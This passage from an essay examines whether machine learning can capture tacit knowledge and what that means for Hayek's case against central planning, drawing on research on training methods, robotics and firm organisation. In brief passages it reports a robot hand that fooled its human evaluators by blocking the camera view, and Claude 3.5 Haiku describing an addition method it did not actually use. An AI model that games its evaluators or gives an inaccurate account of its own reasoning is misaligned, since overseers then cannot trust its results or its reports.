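| One | Stem | 1 | Seven (wrong) | Bar 1, stem 0 |
| Seven | Bar and stem | 1 | Seven (right) | Bar 1, stem 0 |
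| One | Stem | 0 | One (right) | Bar 1, stem 0 |

After two corrections, the program uses the bar and ignores the stem, although nobody wrote that rule. The programmer wrote every step of the procedure, but those steps are for changing the weights and don't describe what a seven looks like.

The second premise of the argument is therefore ambiguous. A computer carries out only the instructions in its code, but the conclusion follows only if somebody has to state the skill itself, and nobody has to. Alan Turing made a similar reply to Lovelace in 1950. He proposed building a machine that could learn as a child does, and expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

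With two squares, anyone can see the rule by looking at the weights. Real handwriting varies more, since some people put a flag on their ones and others put a stroke through their sevens. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described a network with about 60,000 adjustable weights that learned from 60,000 handwritten digits. It misread fewer than 1 per cent of 10,000 new digits, and nobody could tell how it read them just by looking at its weights.

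### Four ways of giving a machine knowledge

Developers now give machines knowledge in four main ways: written rules, examples, human comparisons and practice. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists versions of the last three as the methods for making a language model, which at first only predicts text, more useful.

In a rule-based system, somebody states a rule, a programmer turns it into code, and the computer applies it exactly. The code does not supply the judgement needed to describe a situation in the rule's terms. The medical program MYCIN could use the fact that a patient had severe burns, but a doctor had to decide that the burns were severe and type it in. Developers also give language models principles written in ordinary English, which works only because the models have already learned to handle English without relying on written rules.

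The developer collects cases together with the right answers. The model produces an answer, a formula measures the error, and the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats these steps many times. Language models begin with text that people have already written, and the right answer is the next word. A model trained on countless variations of "the big red ball" will hardly ever produce "the red big ball", just like a four-year-old who has never heard of the rule for ordering adjectives. Few sentences in the training text state that rule, but millions follow it. The examples record people using a skill, which they can do without being able to explain it.

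**Human comparisons.** Sometimes people can neither state what they want nor produce a good example, but can tell which of two attempts is better. Developers collect many such choices and fit a second model that gives each attempt a score. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is one half if the scores are equal and about 88 per cent if A's score is higher by 2. The main model is then trained to produce attempts that score well.

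In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person compared pairs of short clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour. They did not need to be able to do a backflip or describe one. A robot trained with a scoring formula that the researchers had spent two hours writing was less graceful. However, the method also passes on people's mistakes. In another of the team's experiments, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

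Comparisons and other human judgements remain important. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report of a 2026 debate, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said there that developers need large teams because people have to decide how a model should behave in countless situations.

In **practice with feedback**, the model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to high scores. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero played superbly without any maxims to recite, the reverse of Ryle's stupid player.

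To practice a skill, a model needs a goal that somebody can check and an environment where it can try repeatedly. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that people underrate the second requirement. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task at once, each starting from an identical copy of the software. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision determined the outcome. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks this difference is why models improved faster at programming than at using ordinary websites.

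### Does a machine need a body?

By the early 1990s Dreyfus had accepted that his objection to rule-based AI did not apply to networks that learn from examples. But he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had needs and bodies like ours.

Collins disagreed, citing the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had never used her hands, so she learned about much of the world from people talking and reading to her, yet she spoke about it fluently and intelligently. Collins concluded that someone can learn a language with very little bodily experience, as long as they are among people who speak it. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, that other people moved her about, and that she could feel hunger and pain. Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus because they have no body at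 all.

Manual skills should depend on a body more than conversation does, and robots learned many of them in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In September 2026 the company Figure published results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its humanoid robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

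That difference suggests that the robots needed human bodies as well as their own, because they gained a great deal from records of how people behave, and people had acquired those skills with their bodies. Kyle Vedder expects robots to learn as language models have, first by imitating on a large scale and then by practising in simulation. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* treats the second stage, practice that transfers between the real world and a simulated one, as the remaining research problem.

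More surprisingly, general language models now control robots better than systems designed for the purpose. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models took first and second place in November on an index that combines many tests of robot control. On the five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that first year but improved sharply in the next three months.

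These models learned mostly from text, pictures and code, without growing up in a body. Much of what a robot needs to clear a table, such as knowing what to pick up first and noticing that a cup has fallen over, must therefore be available in records people have left. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks in tests on real robots remain unsolved. Even Ege Erdil, a researcher who does not expect full automation until about 2040, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he thinks robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed within a year. There is strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs a humanlike body before it can learn physical skills, but it does not yet show that a machine can learn all of them this way.

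### Does it need to belong to a community?

Collins made a bolder prediction about language than about bodies. In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he wrote that no computer would speak a natural language fluently, or pass a severe version of Turing's test, unless it was fully embedded in human society. He also thought gradual improvements to existing techniques would not get a computer there. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which.

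In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the Turing test with five-minute conversations. When they instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real human. Without that instruction it did much worse. Collins would not consider five minutes with ordinary judges a severe test. For years he had preferred a test in which the machine corrects badly spelled passages, because the right correction often depends on what people in a society take for granted. Current models routinely correct such passages.

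On any ordinary reading, then, Collins was wrong about fluency. He could answer that the models are embedded in society because they learned from what its members wrote, but he would then be conceding that reading a society's records can replace living in it, at least for language. This seems less strange given his own comparison of individuals to parasites, since a language model also draws on what a society knows.

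Collins had also thought that only humans could know the unspoken conventions of traffic. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This shows that the taxis can cope safely with traffic, but it does not show that they understand every glance from another driver. A car that always gave way would also have few crashes, even if it frustrated the drivers behind it.

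His example of the emigrant better shows what models lack. A model whose training ended last year knows last year's slang. It can look up newer usage, but it does not pick it up from the people it talks to or feel their impatience. Schulman said in the 2026 debate that practice with feedback had narrowed models' writing, so that they reuse the same plots and character names. Many openly available models write like Anthropic's Claude because their developers trained them on its output. A novelist who gave every heroine the same name would soon hear complaints and stop. In a 2026 interview with the mathematics teacher Grant Sanderson, Patel discussed the related view that good writing requires an understanding of other minds that AI still lacks.

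### Learning the saxophone from notes

People also get better at a job week by week. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that this was what language models lacked most. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy up transcripts and find good clips from his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. He argued that they could not improve from there the way a human editor would.

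Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries a Charlie Parker piece and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes. No student will learn to play from the notes, however good they become. Patel thought users were in the teacher's position because they could only rewrite the instructions for a model that started afresh each time.

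This is Ryle's point about the chess player and his maxims, but the comparison is not exact. Each saxophone student is a beginner, whereas a language model already has most of the general skills an editor needs. The model is more like the experienced accountant who needs only a few words about a difficult client. Much of what Patel's editors know about him might also fit in a few sentences, if anyone thought to write them. Users can also give a model more than instructions. Patel found that when he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model the result, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement disappeared at the end of the session.

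Patel returned to the problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist had told an AI researcher that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but objected that every laboratory prepares slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks, so building a training programme for each one would cost too much. On this view, a machine could learn the biologist's skill, but she is still valuable because she learned it from a little experience and a few remarks from colleagues.

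By June 2026 Patel was more interested in how a model might keep what it learns. While a model works, it stores a detailed record of the session, and he calculated how detailed by using Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights. The record takes up about 320 kilobytes for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In training, the model had spread what it learned from 15 trillion tokens over weights of 16 bits each, which comes to:

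70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The model therefore stores about 35 million times as much per token during a session as it kept from training. This helps explain why it can learn from a single correction in a session, and why it cannot keep every session forever.

One remedy he described is to train a copy of a model that has been through a long session. The developer adjusts the copy's weights until, without the record of the session, it makes the same predictions as the original. He hoped that this would preserve useful lessons without damaging the model's existing knowledge. Charlie O'Neill, who trains models for the company Baseten, was less hopeful in the September debate. He said that after hundreds of small updates by this method, models begin to lose abilities they acquired earlier. Practice with feedback does less damage because it changes the weights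 very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

Other researchers think the problem will be solved. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of learning from practice, calls this kind of forgetting "totally curable". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the difficulty, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic. Developers are also updating some models faster. O'Neill described a programming model whose makers test a new version every five hours and release it if it has improved. But all its users share that version, so it does not learn one employer's particular preferences.

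Researchers are still experimenting with notes, too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, then faces ten new scenes with only the notes and code it has written. This is close to Patel's saxophone lesson, except that a robot can run code, whereas a student can only read notes. A model may therefore be able to pass on a movement in code that would be useless to a human reader.

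In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. By the time he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve such problems but still could not be his video editor. He expects AI to overcome this limitation by speeding up AI research, and he bases that on the pace of research rather than on evidence that models already learn as his editors do.

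### Does a model know, or only behave as if it knew?

A model that writes good English might have tacit knowledge of grammar, or it might only produce the sentences that someone with such knowledge would. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that which is true depends on what happens inside the model, and that researchers can test which it is.

She starts from an account by the philosopher Martin Davies. An expert system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is in its code or database. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might behave as if it went by the shape of their ears, or equally as if it went by the shape of their pupils. Davies reserved "tacit knowledge" for something in between, in which no rule is written down but the system has an internal structure that does the rule's work.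 He set three conditions:

- What goes into the system and what comes out must mean something, as words do.
- Cases that belong together must share a cause inside the system. For example, one mechanism should produce the answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. A system that had memorised each question separately would fail this condition.
- The inputs that belong together must have a common property that sets off the shared mechanism.

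Davies thought neural networks failed the third condition. A network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no identical property in common. Budding replies that modern language models represent similar words in similar ways, and that this similarity is enough to ensure that the same mechanism processes those words.

Her evidence for a shared cause comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early language model, GPT-J. They altered a small part of the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to differently worded questions about the tower and usually left unrelated answers unchanged, which would not have happened if the model had memorised each sentence separately. Budding is cautious about this result because the change did not always carry over, and because Peter Hase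 and colleagues later found that altering other parts of a model worked about as well, so Meng's team may not have found where the fact was stored.

Budding makes a good case that some models do more than conform to a rule. But her example is an odd one for tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because a model that has the fact about the Eiffel Tower can state it. The fact is tacit only in that no programmer wrote it down. Addition is a better example. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer's rough size while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave a plausible explanation that did not match what had happened. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025),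 in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, likewise warn that the reasoning a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer.

Whether to call this knowledge depends on what else knowledge requires. Some philosophers say it requires beliefs and concepts, and Budding leaves open whether models have them. Anyone who agrees with Polanyi that knowing requires a person who relies on what they know will say that the model only behaves as if it knew how to add. But anyone who counts the cyclist's acquired competence as knowledge has less reason to deny that the model knows how to add, since it also acquired its way of adding.

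Cheng argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no list of readable rules could capture. If such a list could describe everything a model does, Cheng reasons, it would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so no such list can exist.

The history shows only that the rules people managed to write in the 1980s were not good enough. Cheng also argues from the ancient Chinese story of Ding, a cook who carved oxen so skilfully that his knife never grew dull. The best angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the angle of the wrist a moment before. Cheng thinks separate if-then rules cannot describe quantities that depend on one another in this way. Cheng may be right about if-then rules, but equations routinely describe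 such quantities, as Cook's two instructions did for a bicycle's lean and steering.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues even recovered such a description from a small network that had learned by example to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them with sines and cosines, a method they had not taught it, and they wrote out the formula. A more modest version of Cheng's claim is still plausible, because if people could easily write down the rules for a task, they would have little reason to pay for a language model to do it. Nobody has written out everything a large language model does, and a full account might be far too long for anyone to read.

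## Whether machines that learn local knowledge undo Hayek's case

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot because a central authority could not obtain what they knew. But a machine-learning model can learn a skill from records of people using it, even if none of them could describe the skill, and a company can train such a model once and use it everywhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that this removes much of the reason for leaving decisions to local people. They assume AI that can do all human cognitive work, and ask who would then control what.

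### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from the property-rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed between 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so people who work together sometimes have to bargain over what they have earned. Whoever owns the premises and equipment can bargain harder, because they could carry on alone if the talks failed. Ownership therefore gives people a reason to make efforts that no contract could require, such as getting to know the customers.

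So if a café is worthless without what its manager knows, and nobody can separate that knowledge from her, she should own the café. In the slides for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) show this with one local owner and one head office. Some invented numbers make their reasoning easier to follow.

Suppose each hour a week that the manager spends learning what the neighbourhood likes adds £40 to profits if she works with head office, or £20 if she runs the café alone. Each hour that head office spends on tasks such as finding suppliers adds £60 if they work together. Every extra hour is more tiring than the last, so working *x* hours costs either side the equivalent of £2*x*². When they divide the profits, each side gets what it could have earned alone plus half the gain from cooperating.

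If head office owns the café, neither side can earn anything alone, because the manager has no café and head office doesn't know how to run this one. The manager gets half of the £40 that each hour of her work brings in, so she stops after 5 hours, when more effort would cost her more than £20 an hour. If she owns the café, she gets the £20 an hour she could earn alone plus half of the other £20, so she earns £30 an hour and works 7.5 hours. Head office gets £30 for each hour of its own work whoever owns the café, so it works 7.5 hours in both cases.

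Suppose head office trains a model on the café's sales and on recordings of the manager at work. Using the café and the model without her, it could earn £40 for each hour it works. When they cooperate, it now gets £50 an hour and works 12.5 hours.

| Situation | Manager's hours | Head office's hours | Weekly gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manager has the knowledge, and she owns the café | 7.5 | 7.5 | £525 |
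| Only the manager has the knowledge, but head office owns the café | 5 | 7.5 | £487.50 |
| Head office owns the café and a model that has the knowledge | 5 | 12.5 | £587.50 |

The manager should own the café before the model exists, and head office should own it afterwards, even though the manager then makes less effort to learn about the neighbourhood. Copying local knowledge makes central control possible, but central control is better only if the model is good enough. If head office could earn only £10 an hour without the manager, the total in the last row would be about £522, and she should keep the café.

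The manager also loses by the change. After costs, she gets £337.50 a week when she owns the café and £175 when head office owns everything. Head office gains enough to compensate her, for instance by paying her £200 a week for the café. But if it can copy what she knows without asking her and open another café next door, it may not need to pay her anything.

### Keeping track of a hundred cafés

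Even if head office could obtain every manager's knowledge, it might be unable to use it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore consider a chain with *N* cafés, of which head office can keep track of only *K*. They show that if the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that the manager could obtain without head office. In the example above, α was one half. With 100 cafés, coordination needs to multiply the value of a manager's effort by about 7.6 if head office can follow only 20 cafés, but by only about 1.5 if it can follow all 100.

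AI raises *K* because models can read hundreds of pages at once and search much larger records for relevant facts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI also makes more knowledge transferable. Software can read old paper records, and models can learn skills from people's work and find patterns no person had noticed, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments.

They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Some of their evidence goes back to the 1980s, when the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating each store's orders automatically. Across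 American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

These examples show that companies centralise decisions when they can process more information. They provide little evidence about tacit knowledge, because the biscuit chain's rules and Walmart's inventory data were explicit. Large retailers may also have grown because they could negotiate lower prices from suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that the figures are consistent with their theory, and accept that past trends may not continue as AI improves.

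### Passing on the best agents' practice

More direct evidence that a model can pass on skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells software to small American businesses. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat. The company gave some of them an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

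The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations labelled with how they turned out and whether the agent was one of the company's best. The assistant could therefore learn good agents' habits, such as asking more questions before deciding what is wrong and calming angry customers, without anyone having to write them down as rules.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats per hour but solved a slightly smaller share of them, so they solved no more problems per hour than before. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents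 without it did after more than six.

Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, which could have distorted the comparison, but a pilot that gave it to a random half of about 50 agents had similar results. The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages, those who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than before they had it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. These estimates are rough because outages were rare.

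It is less certain how much of what they learned was tacit. An agent who clicks a link to the right document is using explicit knowledge. But the weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because agents' messages also depend on what customers ask.

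A more recent experiment gives reason for caution. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer-service agents at Alibaba. It diagnosed problems and suggested solutions. The agents worked faster and got better ratings, and the weaker ones gained most. But on average, customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversations more than the solutions. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem, perhaps because these agents spent longer away from each chat while handling others.

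Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, say that AI makes tacit knowledge codifiable "to machines but not humans". With the customer-support assistant, for example, the company could codify its best agents' habits in a model and use them without those agents. But this did not make the knowledge explicit, because the company still had no description that a trainer could read out in class.

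Ide and Talamàs model who benefits from AI in a firm where less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass difficult problems to experts. In their model, an AI that only gives advice helps the less knowledgeable most. An AI that can also do the work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can direct many copies of it. Autonomous AI raises total output more, but if it knows only as much as the firm's ordinary workers, the least knowledgeable people lose because it competes with them. The support assistant could only advise, so its results do not show what would happen to novices if the company let a model answer customers directly.

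Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best agents followed the assistant's advice more and more, although it made their work slightly worse. If these agents stop finding their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. The study raises the question of whether companies that train models on workers' conversations should pay the workers for them.

### Could the branches gain instead?

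Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the local manager has tacit knowledge that head office needs. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their paper, points out that the reverse is often true. A restaurant chain's manual already tells each branch how to do most things, while people at head office have skills that are harder to describe, such as marketing and managing suppliers. If AI can copy those skills too, a restaurant could forecast demand and plan its stock on its own as well as a chain does, and might no longer need to belong to one.

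Goldfarb adds that AI may spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Online marketplaces already handle payments and delivery for small sellers, who still decide what to sell. The customer-support study fits this view in one respect, since the assistant left decisions with the agents and helped the weaker ones make better decisions. But the company controlled the assistant, and no agent could take it to another employer.

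Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the reasoning can lead to Goldfarb's conclusion, but reply that head office will still have the advantage where decisions in one branch affect the others. They cite studies in which a single AI agent did better than several working together. Those studies are weak evidence about restaurants, because independent owners compete for customers and can go bankrupt, whereas a team of AI agents usually works on one person's task. Whether head office has the advantage probably varies by industry, since an airline has to fit its flights together but two hairdressers in different towns have little to coordinate.

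Goldfarb also doubts that a theory about firms can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Even a very large café chain buys coffee and rents shops at market prices, and another chain can take its customers. The theory would answer Hayek's argument only if the same gains continued until a single firm owned the economy.

### The bank manager's suspicion

People have hoped before that computers would make such planning possible. Oskar Lange, who had defended planning against Mises and Hayek, later described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* answers those who now have similar hopes for AI, particularly Brynjolfsson and Hitzig.

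Its main example of tacit knowledge is a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, speech rhythm and behavior at earlier meetings, but could not list these signs. A company might train a model on recordings of such meetings. The institute objects that somebody would first have to choose what to record, and might include the words but leave out the handshake. It also thinks the manager pays closer attention than a machine could, because a mistake would damage her reputation and her relationship with the town.

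These are good reasons to expect that a model would miss something. But to decide which should approve loans, the bank needs to know whether the manager or the model predicts repayment more accurately, and it can find out by checking which borrowers repay. The manager might do worse than she thinks, like the interviewers who were confident they could judge candidates well. The Cosmos Institute concedes that people once thought driving was beyond machines, but argues that dealing with people's intentions is a different kind of task. One reader of its essay replied that predictions of what machines can't do have fared poorly over the past decade.

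This objection depends on the knowledge being tacit, and it weakens as models learn more from recordings. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar concession about rare cases, where models have few examples to learn from, and they expect the range of such cases to shrink.

### If people could write everything down

Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, describes the knowledge that concerned Hayek as tacit and also situated, which means that it matters who has it and in what context. A model may overcome the tacitness but leave the knowledge situated. Even if everyone could describe everything they know, a planner would still have trouble with people who lie, news that arrives late and facts that do not exist yet.

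**People may not tell the truth.** A factory manager has a reason to understate this year's capacity if he expects the planner to base next year's target on it. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* adds that business owners who fear expropriation invest less or leave, and that consumers hoard goods, which makes the planner's data unreliable. Being able to put knowledge into words does not solve this problem, because people can still lie about what they know.

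A defender of planning could answer that planners need not ask people what they know, because sensors can record what a factory produces, just as the café's till records what it sells. That removes some opportunities to lie, but people who know what the sensors measure can change what they do. The café manager might push sales of whatever the model counts, or spend less time learning things that head office will copy. In a market, a shipper with an empty hold earns money by offering the space, so he has a reason to reveal it, though he also has reasons to keep some things quiet, such as the lowest price he would accept.

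This objection is not specifically Hayek's. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains that Mises also worried about incentives, whereas Hayek argued that planners would lack the necessary information even if incentives were no problem. A planner with perfectly honest citizens would still face the remaining difficulties.

Hayward argues in *Hayek's Central Thesis at 80* that even plentiful data will often be out of date by the time planners get them. This was a serious difficulty in 1945, when a port might report its empty ships by post. Today a shipping company can report free space as soon as a customer cancels, and a computer can offer it to someone else within seconds. Faster communication has weakened the objection for facts like these, although the planner still has to decide before the ship leaves.

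Expiry is a greater problem for what a model has learned in training. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites Hayek and Polanyi in arguing that developers train most AI in a few places and then freeze it, while shopkeepers and chefs keep learning from their work. The company wants each organisation to train its own models and keep adapting them. It sells tools for doing so and has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about frozen models is sound. A central developer could address this by updating its model every day, as long as the shops keep sending in what they have learned. Thinking Machines makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal can be stated in advance and no relevant facts are known only locally.

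**Some knowledge does not exist until people act.** According to the Cosmos Institute, an entrepreneur who tries a new product creates the knowledge of whether it will sell. In 1979 Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, a portable cassette player that could not record, although the company's surveys had found no demand for one. No planner could have collected the sales figures beforehand, even if everyone had been willing to share what they knew. Masala likewise concludes that algorithms cannot replace competition in discovering what does not yet exist.

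This is the strongest objection to planning by collecting data, but planners can also experiment. A central authority could put a new player in ten shops and see whether it sold. Morita was a senior executive who overruled colleagues, so the Walkman is hardly an example of leaving a decision to the lowest level. The launch was a real test because customers could refuse to buy the Walkman and a rival could have tried the idea if Sony had not. An authority without rivals could run many experiments, but no one else would run the ones it ruled out.

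Another reader of the institute's essay suggested that AI could help companies judge their own ideas and so need fewer trials. That seems right for ideas that resemble earlier ones. AI might have helped in the institute's own story of alertness, which it takes from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees that it is just marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not thought of combining them. A model with information about what was in her kitchen might well have suggested the combination.

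**People may not know yet what they want.** Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* counts people's preferences as local knowledge. Some preferences are tacit. A customer may always choose the table by the window without being able to say why, and a model could learn her preference from her visits. But the Cosmos Institute argues that people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed. If so, before it existed they had no preference for Sony's researchers to discover, not even a tacit one.

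A model might still predict how people would react to something they had never seen, as Morita did after noticing that people took large stereos to the beach. Sellers in a market don't know preferences that haven't formed yet either, but they can make different guesses, and each can lose money on a wrong guess without committing everyone else to it. A planner could imitate this by letting many groups try different products and withdrawing support from the failures. But the more independence the planner gave those groups, the less the system would resemble central planning.

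None of this rules out an economy that is much more centralised than today's. The reader who distrusted predictions about what AI cannot do also compared the human body with an ant colony. Nobody plans every detail of either, but the body is far more centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict more centralisation, not a single plan for everything, so the objections to complete planning do not refute them.

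### Markets that simplify

James C. Scott, who criticised both markets and planners for simplifying too much, used the Greek word *metis* for practical skill adapted to a place, such as knowing how to navigate a particular river. *Markets and Metis* explains that metis differs from most of the examples Hayek gave in 1945 because it is knowing how to do something in a place, not only knowing facts about it. Metis is therefore often tacit as well as local.

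Scott's best-known example is German scientific forestry. Officials who wanted a predictable income from timber defined a standard tree and replaced mixed woodland with rows of similar trees. The new trees were easy to count and did well at first, but foresters had cleared away much of what had kept the old woodland healthy, and the new forests eventually failed. Scott thought large companies simplify in the same way, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay".

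A price can leave out things buyers care about. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how she keeps her chickens, whereas a supermarket shopper sees a price and perhaps the words "free range". Competition can also end traditional ways of working without any official ordering it. Hayek wrote that it exerts "a kind of impersonal compulsion" on people to change how they live.

AI could make this kind of simplification easier. The support agents' messages became more alike after the company introduced one assistant for everyone. That was probably good for customers who had been getting poor answers. But a company that judges every café by its till records may also get rid of a habit that kept the regulars coming back. AI could equally help preserve variety, since a model can keep track of far more details than a forester with a ledger. Whether it reduces or preserves variety depends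 on what the owner measures and rewards.

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that "AI socialism" was only a superficial challenge to Hayek. Even if AI could do all of a planner's calculations, he argued, giving one authority so much power would be dangerous. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information about the harvest, and used it to take as much grain as possible. This objection does not depend on tacit knowledge, and it gets stronger as planners learn more.

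Acemoglu also cites Hayek's remark that knowledge of particular circumstances cannot enter into statistics, and infers that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with such knowledge. That does not follow, because a model can work from the original reports instead of statistics compiled from them.

Acemoglu's deeper concern is that markets may no longer keep knowledge dispersed. A few large companies were leading the development of AI, and much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. People have long used Hayek's argument against regulation, but he thinks regulation may now be necessary to protect the decentralisation Hayek valued. Goldfarb is more hopeful that competition between models will limit any one company's power, though he says this depends partly on regulators. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention laws that let people move their data from one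 company to another. If the café manager could take the records of her work to a rival chain, head office would have to offer her more to stay.
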